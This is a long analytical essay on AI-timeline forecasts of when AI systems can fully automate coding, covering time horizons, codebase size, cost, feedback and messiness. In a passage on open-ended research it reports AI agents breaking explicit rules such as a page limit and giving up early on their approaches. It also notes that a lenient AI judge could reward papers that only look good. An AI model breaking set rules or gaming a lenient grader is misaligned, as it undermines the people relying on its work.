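For most of the seven gaps, the forecasters relied mainly on their own sense of how hard an ability would be to develop. They had better data on long tasks and on cost and speed. METR had tracked the length of the tasks that AI systems could complete, and the prices of older and newer models showed how fast a given ability became cheaper. Lifland and Jurkovic also extrapolated a trend for large codebases, but they based it on much weaker evidence, a rough estimate of how much code METR's tasks involved.

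The table gives each forecaster's median in 2024-months, with the 80% interval in brackets. The FutureSearch figures combine the judgments of two of its forecasters.

| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 18 (2 to 144) | 16 (1 to 125) | 12.7 (1.7 to 48) |
| Engineering complexity | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 11 (2.4 to 33.9) |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 (1 to 48) | 6 (1 to 36) | 13.5 (4.5 to 36) |

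Compared with Lifland and Jurkovic, FutureSearch expected AI to need less time to handle long tasks, but about two to four times as long to handle large codebases and to reach low costs.

### Month-long projects

To close the time-horizon gap, an AI must complete month-long software projects with 80% reliability. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a month because it seemed to them near the low end of how long a difficult coding project takes.

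The forecasters chose 80% as a compromise. METR calculates a task's length from the times of people who succeeded, so an AI that was only as good and as fast as those people would succeed on somewhat less than half of its attempts. But AI systems have more uneven abilities than people do. The forecasters guessed that an early 2025 AI that completed 40% of tasks within human time would complete only 45% to 50% if it had ten times as long. For such systems, they might have required a success rate of 90% or more. They settled on 80% because they expected later systems to be better at planning and correcting mistakes, and because METR already published 80% horizons.

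They calculated the gap from three inputs: the 80% horizon of an AI that has just saturated RE-Bench, the horizon it needs, and the time that each doubling takes. Lifland's intervals were 0.5 to 15 hours, 8 to 1,000 hours, and 0.5 to 18 months. The median of a lognormal distribution is the geometric mean of the two ends of its 80% interval, which is the square root of their product. That gives 2.7 hours, 89 hours and 3 months. The number of doublings is then

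$$n = \log_2\frac{89}{2.7} \approx 5$$

The horizon doubles five times, from 2.7 hours to about 88 hours. At three months per doubling, this takes about 15 months.

Lifland gave a 45% probability to this steady, exponential growth and another 45% to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The five doublings then take 3, 2.7, 2.4, 2.2 and 2 months, or about 12 months in all. In the remaining 10% of cases, each doubling takes 10% longer than the last, and the total is about 18 months.

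The main reason to expect acceleration is that planning and correcting mistakes are general skills. For a person, going from one-month to two-month projects seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure this would carry over to AI, and results on METR's tasks show little sign of it so far. Fithian found that, outside the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so each doubling of that time adds about the same amount of difficulty.

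With only five doublings, the choice of growth pattern changes the gap by a few months, but it matters far more over a longer extrapolation. METR points out that in the AI Futures Project's later model, changing a similar setting can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. An automated coder is an AI that can replace a company's whole coding staff.

Lifland's simulated median for the gap was 18 months, somewhat more than the midpoints suggest. It is doubtful that a requirement of a full working month (160 hours) explains the difference. Reaching 160 hours would take almost six doublings and nearly 18 months, but the interval Lifland entered has its midpoint at 89 hours, closer to half a month. Jurkovic's simulated median was also shorter, at 16 months, although his gap should be slightly longer than Lifland's because he started from a slightly shorter horizon and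 gave acceleration slightly less weight.

These differences are tiny compared with the interval of 2 to 144 months, which is wide mainly because the doubling time is uncertain. Five doublings take two and a half months at the bottom of Lifland's range and seven and a half years at the top. Uncertainty about the horizons widens the interval further, because an AI might have a 15-hour horizon when it saturates RE-Bench and need only an 8-hour one, which would leave no gap.

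Lifland estimated the starting horizon in several steps. An AI that averages 1.5 on RE-Bench does about as well as the best human would in eight hours, and he guessed that this meant a 60% success rate on eight-hour tasks. METR had found that horizons shrink about fivefold when the required success rate rises from 50% to 80%. Lifland guessed a factor of 3.5 for the step from 60% to 80%, which gives an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours. METR's logistic curve implies a factor of about 3.1 and a nearly identical horizon, so the least certain step is the guess of a 60% success rate.

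The forecasters began with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run figure of 7 months, a rate of 3.5 months since 2024, and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. They reduced it to 3 months partly because growth might accelerate before saturation. Another reason was that they expected METR's tasks to become harder in other ways if they became longer, especially by providing less feedback. The time-horizon milestone keeps the tests and clear instructions, so including that difficulty here would have counted it twice.

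Titotal thought it strange that Lifland and Jurkovic required the same horizon in this model, when in the simpler time-horizon extension model Lifland required 10 years and Jurkovic 1.5 months. Much of the discrepancy is explained by the horizon's different purpose in each model. Lifland's 10 years included an allowance for poor feedback and other real-world difficulties, which are separate gaps in the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

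### How far current systems have come

Horizons have grown quickly since the forecast. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40. Faisal reports a horizon of a work week, or about 40 hours, for the best models in November, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The doubling time of 3.6 months is close to the 3 months that Lifland had assumed.

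If the 40 hours is a 50% horizon, like METR's usual headline figures, the 80% horizon is probably around 10 hours, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon. Reaching the milestone of 89 hours from there would take just over three doublings, or about 11 months at the current pace.

The other conversion concerns whose working time defines the horizon. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic clarified that this gap refers to the time needed by top experts, who are faster than METR's contractors. They suggested that measuring by experts' time might reduce horizons by a factor of about five. The 80% horizon would then be about 2 hours, and reaching 89 hours would take about 20 months.

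Two hours is close to the 2.7 hours Lifland expected at saturation, which his median forecast placed around the end of 2026. His forecast therefore looks reasonable so far on his own scale. The comparison is rough, because a factor-of-two error in either conversion would change the result by one doubling.

The observed months are also calendar months, so each contains more than one 2024-month of progress if AI assistance has made research faster than it was in 2024. Newsroom America mentions a METR study from November that found AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. At that speed, a doubling time of 3.6 calendar months would correspond to about seven 2024-months, and the gap would be more than twice as large as Lifland estimated. Crossing the gap would take no longer in calendar time if the faster pace continued.

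### Why long horizons are hard to measure

On May 8, 2026, METR published a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its task suite. The time-horizon milestone is far above that limit.

The main problem was a shortage of long tasks. According to METR's note on modelling assumptions (2026), the roughly 230 tasks ranged from one second to more than 20 hours, and none was longer than 30 hours. Once an AI passes most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the few it fails. Even Claude Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, had a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

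METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks, but timing people on tasks this long takes many hours of work. Three attempts at each of ten month-long tasks would take 4,800 hours, almost twice the time professionals spent on all attempts in METR's original study. For many long tasks, METR has instead estimated how long people would take. If these estimates are consistently too high or too low, they would distort both the time horizons and the recent trend. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis found the doubling time robust in other respects but could not rule out a similar bias. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, their times would make those tasks look too short, and the measured doubling time could be wrong.

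The shape of the fitted curve also affects the estimated horizons, especially the 80% horizon that the milestone uses. METR's logistic curve has only two adjustable numbers and is very sensitive to occasional failures on easy tasks. Such failures flatten the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternatives reduced the 50% horizon by up to 35% and increased the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A doubled 80% horizon would bring the milestone one doubling closer. With the logistic curve, an AI's 80% horizon can even fall when the AI gets better at very hard tasks.

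Higher reliability is even harder to measure. In a January 2026 note on the limits of its method, METR estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. Some work is worth handing to an AI only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes are serious or hard to notice. METR also warned that doubling an AI's horizon doesn't double the amount of work it can automate. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure may take a person longer to fix.

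METR also calls speculation about month- or year-long horizons "fraught". Most projects of that length involve other people, unlike METR's tasks, and there is no single correct way to extend the task suite. Two evaluators could add equally reasonable month-long tasks and find different trends. This problem affects the time-horizon milestone less because the milestone specifies clear instructions, tests and a limit on the amount of code, so an evaluator could build tasks to match it. But the forecasters extrapolated their trend from much shorter tasks, and Kinniment and colleagues, including Jurkovic, state in the title of their November update that AI capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

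### Large codebases

The engineering-complexity milestone makes the projects larger without making them longer, with more than 20,000 changed lines in files that contain over 500,000.

To treat this as a trend, Lifland and Jurkovic counted the lines a task changes and the total lines in the files it touches. A typical RE-Bench solution changes about 250 lines in files totaling 500 lines. In a very rough analysis of METR's tasks, both numbers grew in proportion to the time horizon. A working month is 20 times as long as eight hours, and they concluded that a month-long task would change about 10,000 lines in files totaling 20,000. Multiplying the RE-Bench figures by 20 gives only half that, but an error of this size hardly matters in such a rough estimate.

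From there, the number of changed lines has to double and the total length of the files has to grow 25-fold. Lifland thought changed lines matter more to a task's difficulty, so he treated the whole step as a fourfold increase in code, or two doublings, which would take six months at three months each. He halved this to three months because he expected AI to master larger amounts of code faster if nothing else about the tasks became harder. He then divided and multiplied that estimate by six to get an interval of 0.5 to 18 months. Jurkovic accepted this reasoning.

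The result depends heavily on how much weight Lifland gives the total length. Counting the full 25-fold increase would have meant 4.6 doublings, and the same method would have given a gap of about seven months.

FutureSearch's 11-month estimate reflects doubt about whether the trend applies at all. Its forecasters noted that there were few data points. They were also unsure how hard it is to write a new program compared with finding and fixing bugs in an existing one of the same length. Fixing the bugs may require changing perhaps only 1% of the lines, but an AI might need to understand a million lines to do it. The forecasters also considered whether companies would have to generate artificial training data for projects of this size, which could be a huge challenge.

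The design of METR's tasks supports this doubt. The tasks require little background knowledge, so the files are typically only about twice as long as the changes made to them. At the milestone, they are 25 times as long. The two measures grow together in METR's data, so the data can't be used to predict what happens when one grows much faster. The hard part may be finding the right 20,000 lines among half a million. Lifland's best counterargument is that an AI able to work on one project for a month would already have most of the necessary skills. It would also have time in that month to learn an unfamiliar codebase, as a new employee would.

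The forecasters may have been estimating for different codebase sizes. FutureSearch's reasoning refers to a codebase of 100,000 lines, not 500,000, and Lifland also mentions 100,000 in his notes on a later gap. The figure may have changed while they were working. If FutureSearch's estimate of 11 months was for 100,000 lines, its estimate for 500,000 should be higher, and its disagreement with Lifland would be larger than it appears.

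In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, Titotal found a different inconsistency. Lifland assumed a doubling time of three months for this gap, but his model already has that doubling time at saturation, when the horizon is only about two and a half hours. If growth is superexponential, doublings should be faster by the time AI reaches month-long tasks. Titotal counted eight doublings in between and concluded that the doubling time should have fallen to 1.2 months.

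The objection is right, but the count is too high. The forecasters define a month as 160 working hours, which is 64 times two and a half hours, or six doublings. Eight would lead to 640 hours, close to the length of a calendar month with nights and weekends included. After six doublings that each take 10% less time, the doubling time is

$$3 \times 0.9^6 \approx 1.6 \text{ months}$$

Lifland's two doublings of code would then take about three months instead of six, and halving that gives a gap of about a month and a half. The correction applies only when growth is superexponential, and it removes at most a month and a half from a forecast that spans years. The forecasters replied that titotal might be right, and in their next model they stopped estimating parts of the gap separately. The forecast depends much more on whether large codebases are a different kind of problem, since FutureSearch's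 answer to that question added eight months.

### Cost and speed

The cost-and-speed gap is the time an AI needs to go from matching an engineer's cost and speed to meeting the SC requirement of 30 copies per engineer, each working at 30 times an engineer's speed. The forecasters estimated it from how quickly existing abilities had become cheaper.

If the cost of an ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a fall by a factor of *F* takes

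$$t = \frac{\ln F}{\ln r}\ \text{years}$$

The rates available in early 2025 varied widely.

| Yearly fall in cost | Evidence | Months for a 30-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | Jurkovic's and FutureSearch's reading of model prices | 18 |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI's median across several benchmarks | 10 |
| 200-fold | Epoch AI's median for trends from January 2024 | 8 |
| 1,000-fold | Two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on RE-Bench | 6 |

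Jurkovic's reading was cautious. OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $30 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $60 per million output tokens. About 18 months later, GPT-4o mini performed similarly on benchmarks for $0.15 and $0.60. The price therefore fell at least 100-fold, or more than 20-fold a year.

Epoch AI's figures probably understate the savings for an AI engineer. They come mostly from question-answering tests and cover only the price per token, while a model that works on long projects can also become cheaper by using fewer tokens. RE-Bench captures the savings from using fewer tokens, but its rate comes from a single comparison between two versions, and Lifland discounted it because later data suggested that the improvement between them was unusually large.

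Lifland estimated that a 30-fold fall in cost would take roughly 0.35 to 1.5 years. He then widened the range because lower costs don't guarantee higher speed. In Epoch AI's data, a 300-fold fall in cost came with only a 3.5-fold increase in speed. But a model that needs a tenth as many tokens costs a tenth as much and finishes about ten times as fast. Lifland expected progress on the SC to look more like this, with models becoming more capable instead of companies switching to small, cheap ones. His final range was 0.1 to 4 years, which he entered as 1 to 48 months.

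Jurkovic thought the first systems with an SC's abilities might be so expensive that their cost would have to fall by a factor of 10 to 100 before they were cheaper than an engineer. But the earlier milestones already require AI to do the work at human cost, so high initial prices should delay those milestones instead of lengthening this gap. He also thought companies might keep their models cheap from the start.

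FutureSearch treated speed as a separate requirement. If speed improved as costs fell, Epoch AI's 50-fold rate would give 10.5 months. If it did not, the requirement would be a 900-fold improvement (30 times 30), which would take about three years at the 10-fold rate. FutureSearch considered this too conservative because AI already works faster than people. If AI is already five times as fast, the requirement falls to 180-fold, which would take a little over two years. FutureSearch's median of 13.5 months is close to the most optimistic of these cases.

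In December 2025, Lifland added a correction saying that he had combined speed with cost, while the definition of an SC sets targets for speed and the number of copies. A faster copy costs more to run because it produces more tokens per second, so the same budget pays for fewer copies.

To combine the two targets, he assumed that doubling workers' speed is worth as much as quadrupling their number. Extra workers help less than extra speed because some steps have to wait for others. A 30-fold increase in speed is therefore worth a 900-fold (30²) increase in workers. Since the company also needs 30 times as many copies, it needs the equivalent of 27,000 times as much labor.

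For Epoch AI's data, Lifland assumed that over nine months tokens become 30 times cheaper and models run twice as fast. Each copy then uses twice as many tokens per second, so the budget pays for 15 times as many copies. The doubled speed counts as a further factor of 4, which makes 60 in total:

$$\frac{\ln 27{,}000}{\ln\left(60^{12/9}\right)} \approx 1.9 \text{ years}$$

On RE-Bench, models needed a tenth of the tokens after four months. They finished ten times as fast, and the number of copies stayed the same. That counts as a 100-fold increase every four months:

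$$\frac{\ln 27{,}000}{\ln\left(100^{3}\right)} \approx 0.7 \text{ years}$$

These are about 22 and 9 months, both longer than Lifland's original median of 6.9 months. Their geometric mean is about 14 months, almost exactly FutureSearch's estimate.

Some of the difference between them comes from the value Lifland placed on speed. If a worker who is twice as fast is worth only two workers, the target is 900-fold, and the estimates become 1.5 years using Epoch AI's data and 1 year using RE-Bench. Lifland's assumption is more plausible for coding projects whose steps depend on one another, but he gave no evidence for the exact figure.

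The gap would be shorter on either set of data if AI systems were already faster and cheaper than people when they reached the earlier milestones. Lifland and Jurkovic found that AI systems in METR's tests were already about five times as fast as people and, on average, perhaps 5 to 10 times cheaper. Their simpler time-horizon extension model starts from those measurements, so they allowed only 4 months for cost and speed. The benchmarks-and-gaps model includes no such head start because its earlier milestones assume human cost and speed. Whether it should include one depends on how much computation an AI will need for month-long projects, which is hard to estimate from tests that take a few hours.

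## Working without clear feedback in messy settings

An AI that reaches the engineering-complexity milestone can work on half a million lines of code, but it has precise instructions and tests that show whether its changes work. To reach the *feedback-loops* milestone, it must work without either, from only a vague description of the goal. The projects are just as large, and the AI must still succeed 80% of the time.

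Lifland estimated this gap at six 2024-months, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 45. Jurkovic estimated 3 (0.5 to 18) and FutureSearch 18.3 (1.7 to 58). FutureSearch's median is about 14 months above the average of the other two, a larger difference than for any other gap. Schwarz calls this gap FutureSearch's "biggest crux".

### How the forecasters got their numbers

Lifland began with best-of-K, a method that works only when a scoring program shows which attempt is best. He guessed that making up for its loss would take 1 to 18 months of progress. He also guessed that losing it covers only 5% to 50% of the distance to tasks whose results are very hard to evaluate, so he multiplied by 2 to 10. Finally, he expected AI to have covered 50% to 90% of the whole distance by the time it could handle massive coding projects, since these already involve a lot of poor feedback, which left 10% to 50%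 to go. He used o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to combine the three ranges, and the result of roughly 0.8 to 45 months seemed about right to him.

The calculation is easy to repeat if each range is the 80% interval of an independent lognormal distribution. The median of the product is then the product of the medians:

$$\sqrt{1 \cdot 18} \times \sqrt{2 \cdot 10} \times \sqrt{0.1 \cdot 0.5} \approx 4.2 \text{ months}$$

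Multiplying the lower ends together and the upper ends together would give 0.2 to 90 months, which is too wide because the three inputs are unlikely to be extreme in the same direction at once. Let $w_i$ be the factor by which the upper end of range *i* exceeds its median. The factor *w* for the product satisfies

$$(\ln w)^2 = (\ln w_1)^2 + (\ln w_2)^2 + (\ln w_3)^2$$

The three factors are 4.2, 2.2 and 2.2, which makes *w* about 6.3 and the interval about 0.7 to 27 months. This interval is narrower than the one Lifland used, and its median is lower.

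The second range is probably a slip. If losing best-of-K is 5% of the distance, the whole distance is 20 times as long, so the multiplier should run from 2 to 20. With that change, the median is 6.0 months and the interval is 0.8 to 45, the same figures Lifland and Jurkovic published. The mistake seems to be in the written explanation, not the estimate.

The inputs are still guesses, and they may not be independent. If AI systems succeed mainly by trying many things and keeping what works, losing the scores would hurt their performance a lot, and long projects with tests would have taught them little about working without tests. The first and third inputs would then tend to be large together, so the interval should be wider. Lifland also noted that his inputs ought to describe a version of RE-Bench with much longer tasks and far more code than the existing one.

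Jurkovic estimated that best-of-K is worth 4 to 8 months of progress on RE-Bench and that this is about a third of the gap, which makes the whole gap 12 to 24 months. He expected AI to have closed half of it by the time it could do very long projects, leaving 6 to 12 months.

He also used METR's data on *messiness*, a score based on the real-world features a task has that tidy benchmark tasks lack. He took the best success rate on the messier tasks and looked up when AI had first exceeded it on the tidier ones. For tasks under an hour, the best rate was about 60%, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. A version of GPT-4 had passed that rate on tidier tasks 15 months earlier. For longer tasks, the best rate was about 10%, from o1 in December 2024, and GPT-4o had passed it on tidier tasks 7 months earlier. Jurkovic considered the longer tasks more relevant to the milestone.

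His final median of 3 months is lower than any of these figures. He gives a reason only for the lower end of his interval, which is that training on easily checked tasks might carry over well to other work, so the gap could be very small. But the model calculates the median from the two ends of the interval, so reducing the lower end to 0.5 also reduces the median, to √(0.5 × 18) = 3. With the same upper end, a median of 7 would have needed a lower end of 2.7. The low median may therefore be partly a side effect of how he had to express his uncertainty.

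FutureSearch's numbers have the opposite problem. Its stated median is 18.3 months, but a lognormal with an interval of 1.7 to 58 months has a median of 9.9. If the simulation derived FutureSearch's median from the interval, as the write-up says it did for this type of gap, the disagreement was much smaller in the forecast than the stated medians suggest.

### Whether long projects already teach the skill

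Lifland expects a small gap mainly because long projects contain vague subtasks. Even when a month-long project comes with a full set of tests, an engineer has to make many decisions that no test checks at the time, such as how to organize the code so that a change in week three will be easy. An AI that can finish such projects has probably learned to make these decisions.

FutureSearch partly agreed. Its forecasters thought that AI would probably be good at planning by this stage, which should help when feedback is poor, and that coding for AI research is an easier case than work in general. But they thought that if AI had reached the earlier milestones without becoming good at planning, planning could be the main bottleneck for this one.

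The argument for a large gap starts with how companies train AI. Schwarz points out that the feedback comes from human raters, models that imitate them, or automatic checks such as tests of the code. None of these is easy to get for a long project with a vague goal. If people need six months to produce an example of such a project or to verify the result, he finds it hard to imagine that developing an AI to do it would take much less time.

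This is a good reason to expect some delay, but it doesn't mean every improvement takes six months. A company can collect many examples at once, and it already has records of projects its engineers have finished. The argument is stronger if AI has to learn from its own long attempts, because each round of training would then have to wait for new results.

FutureSearch also cited evidence that AI agents depended heavily on feedback in RE-Bench. The agents ran the scoring program about 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts, and much of their success came from adjusting the initial settings until the score improved. This comparison probably exaggerates the dependence, because AI systems in METR's tests worked about five times as fast as people. For the same amount of work, they may have checked their scores only about twice as often. FutureSearch expected this difference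 to mostly disappear by the time AI reached the milestone.

Lifland also doubted his own intuition. Progress on easily scored benchmarks had repeatedly surprised him, but the practical effects had been smaller than he would have expected from the scores. He thought AI might keep improving on checkable tasks largely through trial and error, which would not help much with vague ones. His upper limit of 45 months allows for this possibility.

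### Why a difference in scores is not a lag

A study can show that AI does worse on messy work today, but not how large the gap will be when AI reaches the preceding milestone. That also depends on how fast AI improves at both messy and less messy work.

Suppose AI is now as good at messy tasks as it was at tidy ones *L* months ago, and that its ability on messy tasks improves at a fraction *r* of the speed. When AI reaches some level on tidy tasks *T* months from now, the further wait until it reaches that level on messy tasks is

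$$\frac{T+L}{r} - T$$

If the speeds are equal, *r* is 1 and the wait is always *L*. But if *L* is 7 months and messy ability improves at three quarters of the speed, the wait two years from now will be about 17 months. A forecaster who assumed a fixed lag of 7 months would predict the messy ability about 10 months too early.

Most studies report success rates, and a difference in success rates can grow or shrink while the time lag stays the same. In this invented example, the success rate on messy tasks always equals the rate on tidy tasks one year earlier.

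| Year | Tidy tasks | Messy tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 9 points |
| 2 | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| 3 | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 4 | 99% | 90% | 9 points |

Looking at only part of the period could be misleading, because AI seemed to fall further behind on messy work in the first two years, while the problem seemed to be going away on its own in the last two.

### Messiness in METR's tasks

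Kwa and colleagues checked their longer tasks for 16 features that they expected to be common in real work and difficult for AI. These included a novel situation, a limited resource, an environment that changes by itself and the possibility of an irreversible mistake. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

At a given task length, each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. The researchers also noticed that agents often could not tell whether their solution was correct unless they had tests or another easy way to check it. Two of the tasks that were hardest for their length asked the agent to work out a hidden function with probes that each used substantial resources.

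From January 2023 on, however, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points among both the messier and the tidier tasks, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is the best available evidence for a roughly fixed lag because it covers several generations of models. But it covers only about two years, and equal gains in percentage points do not prove that the lag was constant.

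The messier tasks were also not very messy. The average score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8, while the researchers estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. A program scored every task, so none fully lacked the feedback that the feedback-loops milestone removes. But the researchers chose the messiness features partly because they seemed difficult for the AI of the time, which probably exaggerates how much messiness matters. Lifland and Jurkovic recommended that later forecasts use METR's messiness score alongside or instead of their milestone, an option they had not had time to explore.

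### Automatic tests compared with human review

People can also measure what automatic scoring misses by reviewing work that has passed it. METR tried this after a puzzling result in early 2025, when experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI even though the models could do many hour-long test tasks. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real issues from two large open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent had a clear description of each issue but could not see the tests METR would use to score its work.

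The model's solutions passed all the tests 38% of the time, about what its one-hour time horizon would suggest. METR's staff then reviewed 15 solutions in detail and found none that a project could have accepted unchanged. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one still had an error in its main function. The reviewers estimated that fixing a solution that had passed would take 26 minutes on average, a third of the time the original developer took to do the whole job.

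The sample is very small, and the reviewers were not the people who maintain the projects. Large open-source projects also have stricter standards than much other software. Because METR tested only one model, the results can't show a trend. METR suggested that AI might be improving as quickly at these harder-to-check parts of the job as at the others, but from a lower level.

A larger study by METR (2026) compared five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to problems in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the solutions had passed the benchmark's automatic tests, and METR's main comparison counted any that failed as rejected. METR also included 47 human-written solutions that the projects had accepted, without telling the maintainers which solutions were written by humans.

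The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human solutions, so some of their rejections reflect personal judgment or changing standards. METR corrected for this by dividing the AI acceptance rates by 68%. The corrected rates were still 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests.

The difference seemed to grow, with success as judged by the maintainers rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the automatic scores (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the figure fell to 4.1 (standard error 12.1), and in one of the three projects the maintainers' results improved faster than the automatic scores. METR treats this as weak evidence. It is even weaker evidence about the gap in months, because a fixed lag can produce a widening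 difference in scores.

METR also calculated time horizons from the same data, which allows an estimate of the lag by Jurkovic's method. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes according to the automatic tests but 8 minutes according to the maintainers. On the automatic tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 4 minutes in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 31 minutes in February 2025. AI therefore passed 8 minutes on the automatic tests between 7 and 15 months before Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out.

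That happens to match the range of Jurkovic's two figures, but it is a rough estimate because SWE-bench Verified contains too narrow a range of task lengths to measure these horizons well. The maintainers' horizons for the five models also moved up and down between 2 and 8 minutes, so they can't show whether the lag was growing.

If the lag is 7 to 15 months and skill at long projects removes half of it, as Jurkovic assumed, 3.5 to 7.5 months remain. Lifland's 6 months fits this range, and Jurkovic's 3 is slightly below it. But there is good reason to think the real gap is larger. The human solutions in METR's sample changed only about 17 lines on average and the problems were well described, while the milestone involves more than 20,000 changed lines and a vague request. Misunderstanding a request probably does much more damage over a month of work than in a short repair.

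Some of the lag may be easy to remove, though. The agents had only one attempt and received no comments from the maintainers, while a human developer would normally revise a rejected solution. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the remaining code quality problems. Code quality, rather than passing tests, also accounted for most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

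### Open-ended research

Two 2026 studies gave AI much less guidance. Both also tested whether it could come up with good research ideas, a skill that the definition of a superhuman coder leaves out, so their results can't simply be converted into a longer feedback-loops gap.

In July, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) published *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, in which they gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for the conference, and the original authors graded the result.

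The authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. But the agents had done all the engineering with almost no human help. They ran hundreds of experiments and fixed problems with the rented computers, and the researchers had to repair only one fault, in the software that ran the agent. This surprised the team. Before the study, nine of the eleven colleagues who responded had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

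The agents struggled most with deciding what to do when results were disappointing. In one run, the agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no solution of this kind existed. Both agents could ask other AI systems to review their drafts, and many of the reviews pointed out the same problems human experts later found. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of designing better experiments. They also broke explicit rules, including the conference's page limit, and left more than half their model budget unspent.

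Choosing a promising hypothesis is a matter of research taste, but some of these failures would also matter in a coding project with a vague goal. An engineer has to recognize that a design isn't working, start again while there is still time, and remember the client's original request several days into the project. The study is therefore some evidence for a substantial feedback-loops gap, but it doesn't show how many months the gap would take to close.

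The AI reviews are relevant to Schwarz's argument about training. If AI could judge messy work reliably, companies could use its judgments as rewards where no automatic test exists, and the gap might close much faster. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, which was promising, but both papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether it recognized poor work or would have rejected anything. One outside reviewing tool recommended acceptance for early drafts, and both agents gave its opinion too much weight. Training a model to satisfy a lenient judge like that could teach it to write papers that only look good.

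Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors knew they were grading AI. Some of the lead researchers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and a different agent program, and most of the same failures appeared. The new agent found a more realistic dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, a similar agent with an older Claude model built and released an iPhone app by itself. Open-ended software work may therefore be considerably easier for AI than open-ended research.

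In October, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) described an Epoch AI test of whether AI agents could invent a new training method. Owen and Bye compared the agents' inventions with a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. None of the AI models had seen the human method. The best attempt achieved 15% of that method's improvement, even though the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

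This result is weaker evidence about missing feedback than it might seem. How much a training method improves a model is measurable, so the goal was much clearer than "write a good paper". The agents still did badly, which suggests that a lack of good ideas can hold AI back even when it can check its progress. Counting the whole shortfall as part of the feedback-loops gap would add time for coming up with good ideas, an ability that a superhuman coder doesn't need.

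Neither study can show whether AI is catching up, because each tested models from a single period. The team behind the NeurIPS experiment plans to repeat it regularly with new papers, according to AI as Normal Technology, a newsletter by members of the team. Repeated scores could show how quickly AI is improving at open-ended research. To estimate a lag in months, the team would also need to track the same models on similar work with clear goals and automatic scoring.

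## Working with others inside an organization, and the unknown remainder

An AI that has reached the feedback-loops milestone can turn a vague request into a large working program. At an AI company, that program has to fit with the ones other people are building, and the people who asked for it may want different things. Lifland and Jurkovic account for this by adding small gaps for parallel projects and for specialization in a company's own work. They put anything their list leaves out into a gap called "other". The table gives each forecaster's median in 2024-months, with the 80% interval in brackets.

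| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel projects | 1.4 (0.5 to 4) | 1.2 (0.5 to 3) | 2 (0.7 to 5.3) |
| Specialization | 1.7 (0.5 to 6) | 0.4 (0.1 to 2) | 2.4 (0.5 to 4.7) |
| Other | 5.5 (1 to 30) | 3 (0.5 to 18) | 14.7 (2 to 58.8) |

All the forecasters expected parallel projects and specialization combined to take less than five months of progress. They disagreed much more about the remainder, where FutureSearch's median was about ten months above the average of the other two.

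### Why parallel projects and specialization look easy

Parallel projects might be the programs that train a model, run experiments on it and analyze the results. Lifland thinks a model able to finish very long projects and change files totaling 100,000 lines already has most of the necessary skills. FutureSearch agrees, and adds that experience working without tests should help when programs interact in complicated ways. Jurkovic gives a number without explaining it.

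Reliability alone could make this gap longer. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of month-long projects, as the feedback-loops milestone requires, and is then assigned three such projects that must all work. If failures are independent, all three succeed only 0.8³, or 51%, of the time. To raise that to 80%, the agent needs a success rate of about 93% on each project. On METR's logistic curve with β equal to 1, its time horizon would have to be 3.2 times as long. That is 1.7 doublings, or about five months at Lifland's three months per doubling. This calculation is pessimistic because an agent can run the programs together and repair what breaks, and because the milestone doesn't require each project to take a month. But the gap can be as short as 1.4 months only if combining projects adds very little work.

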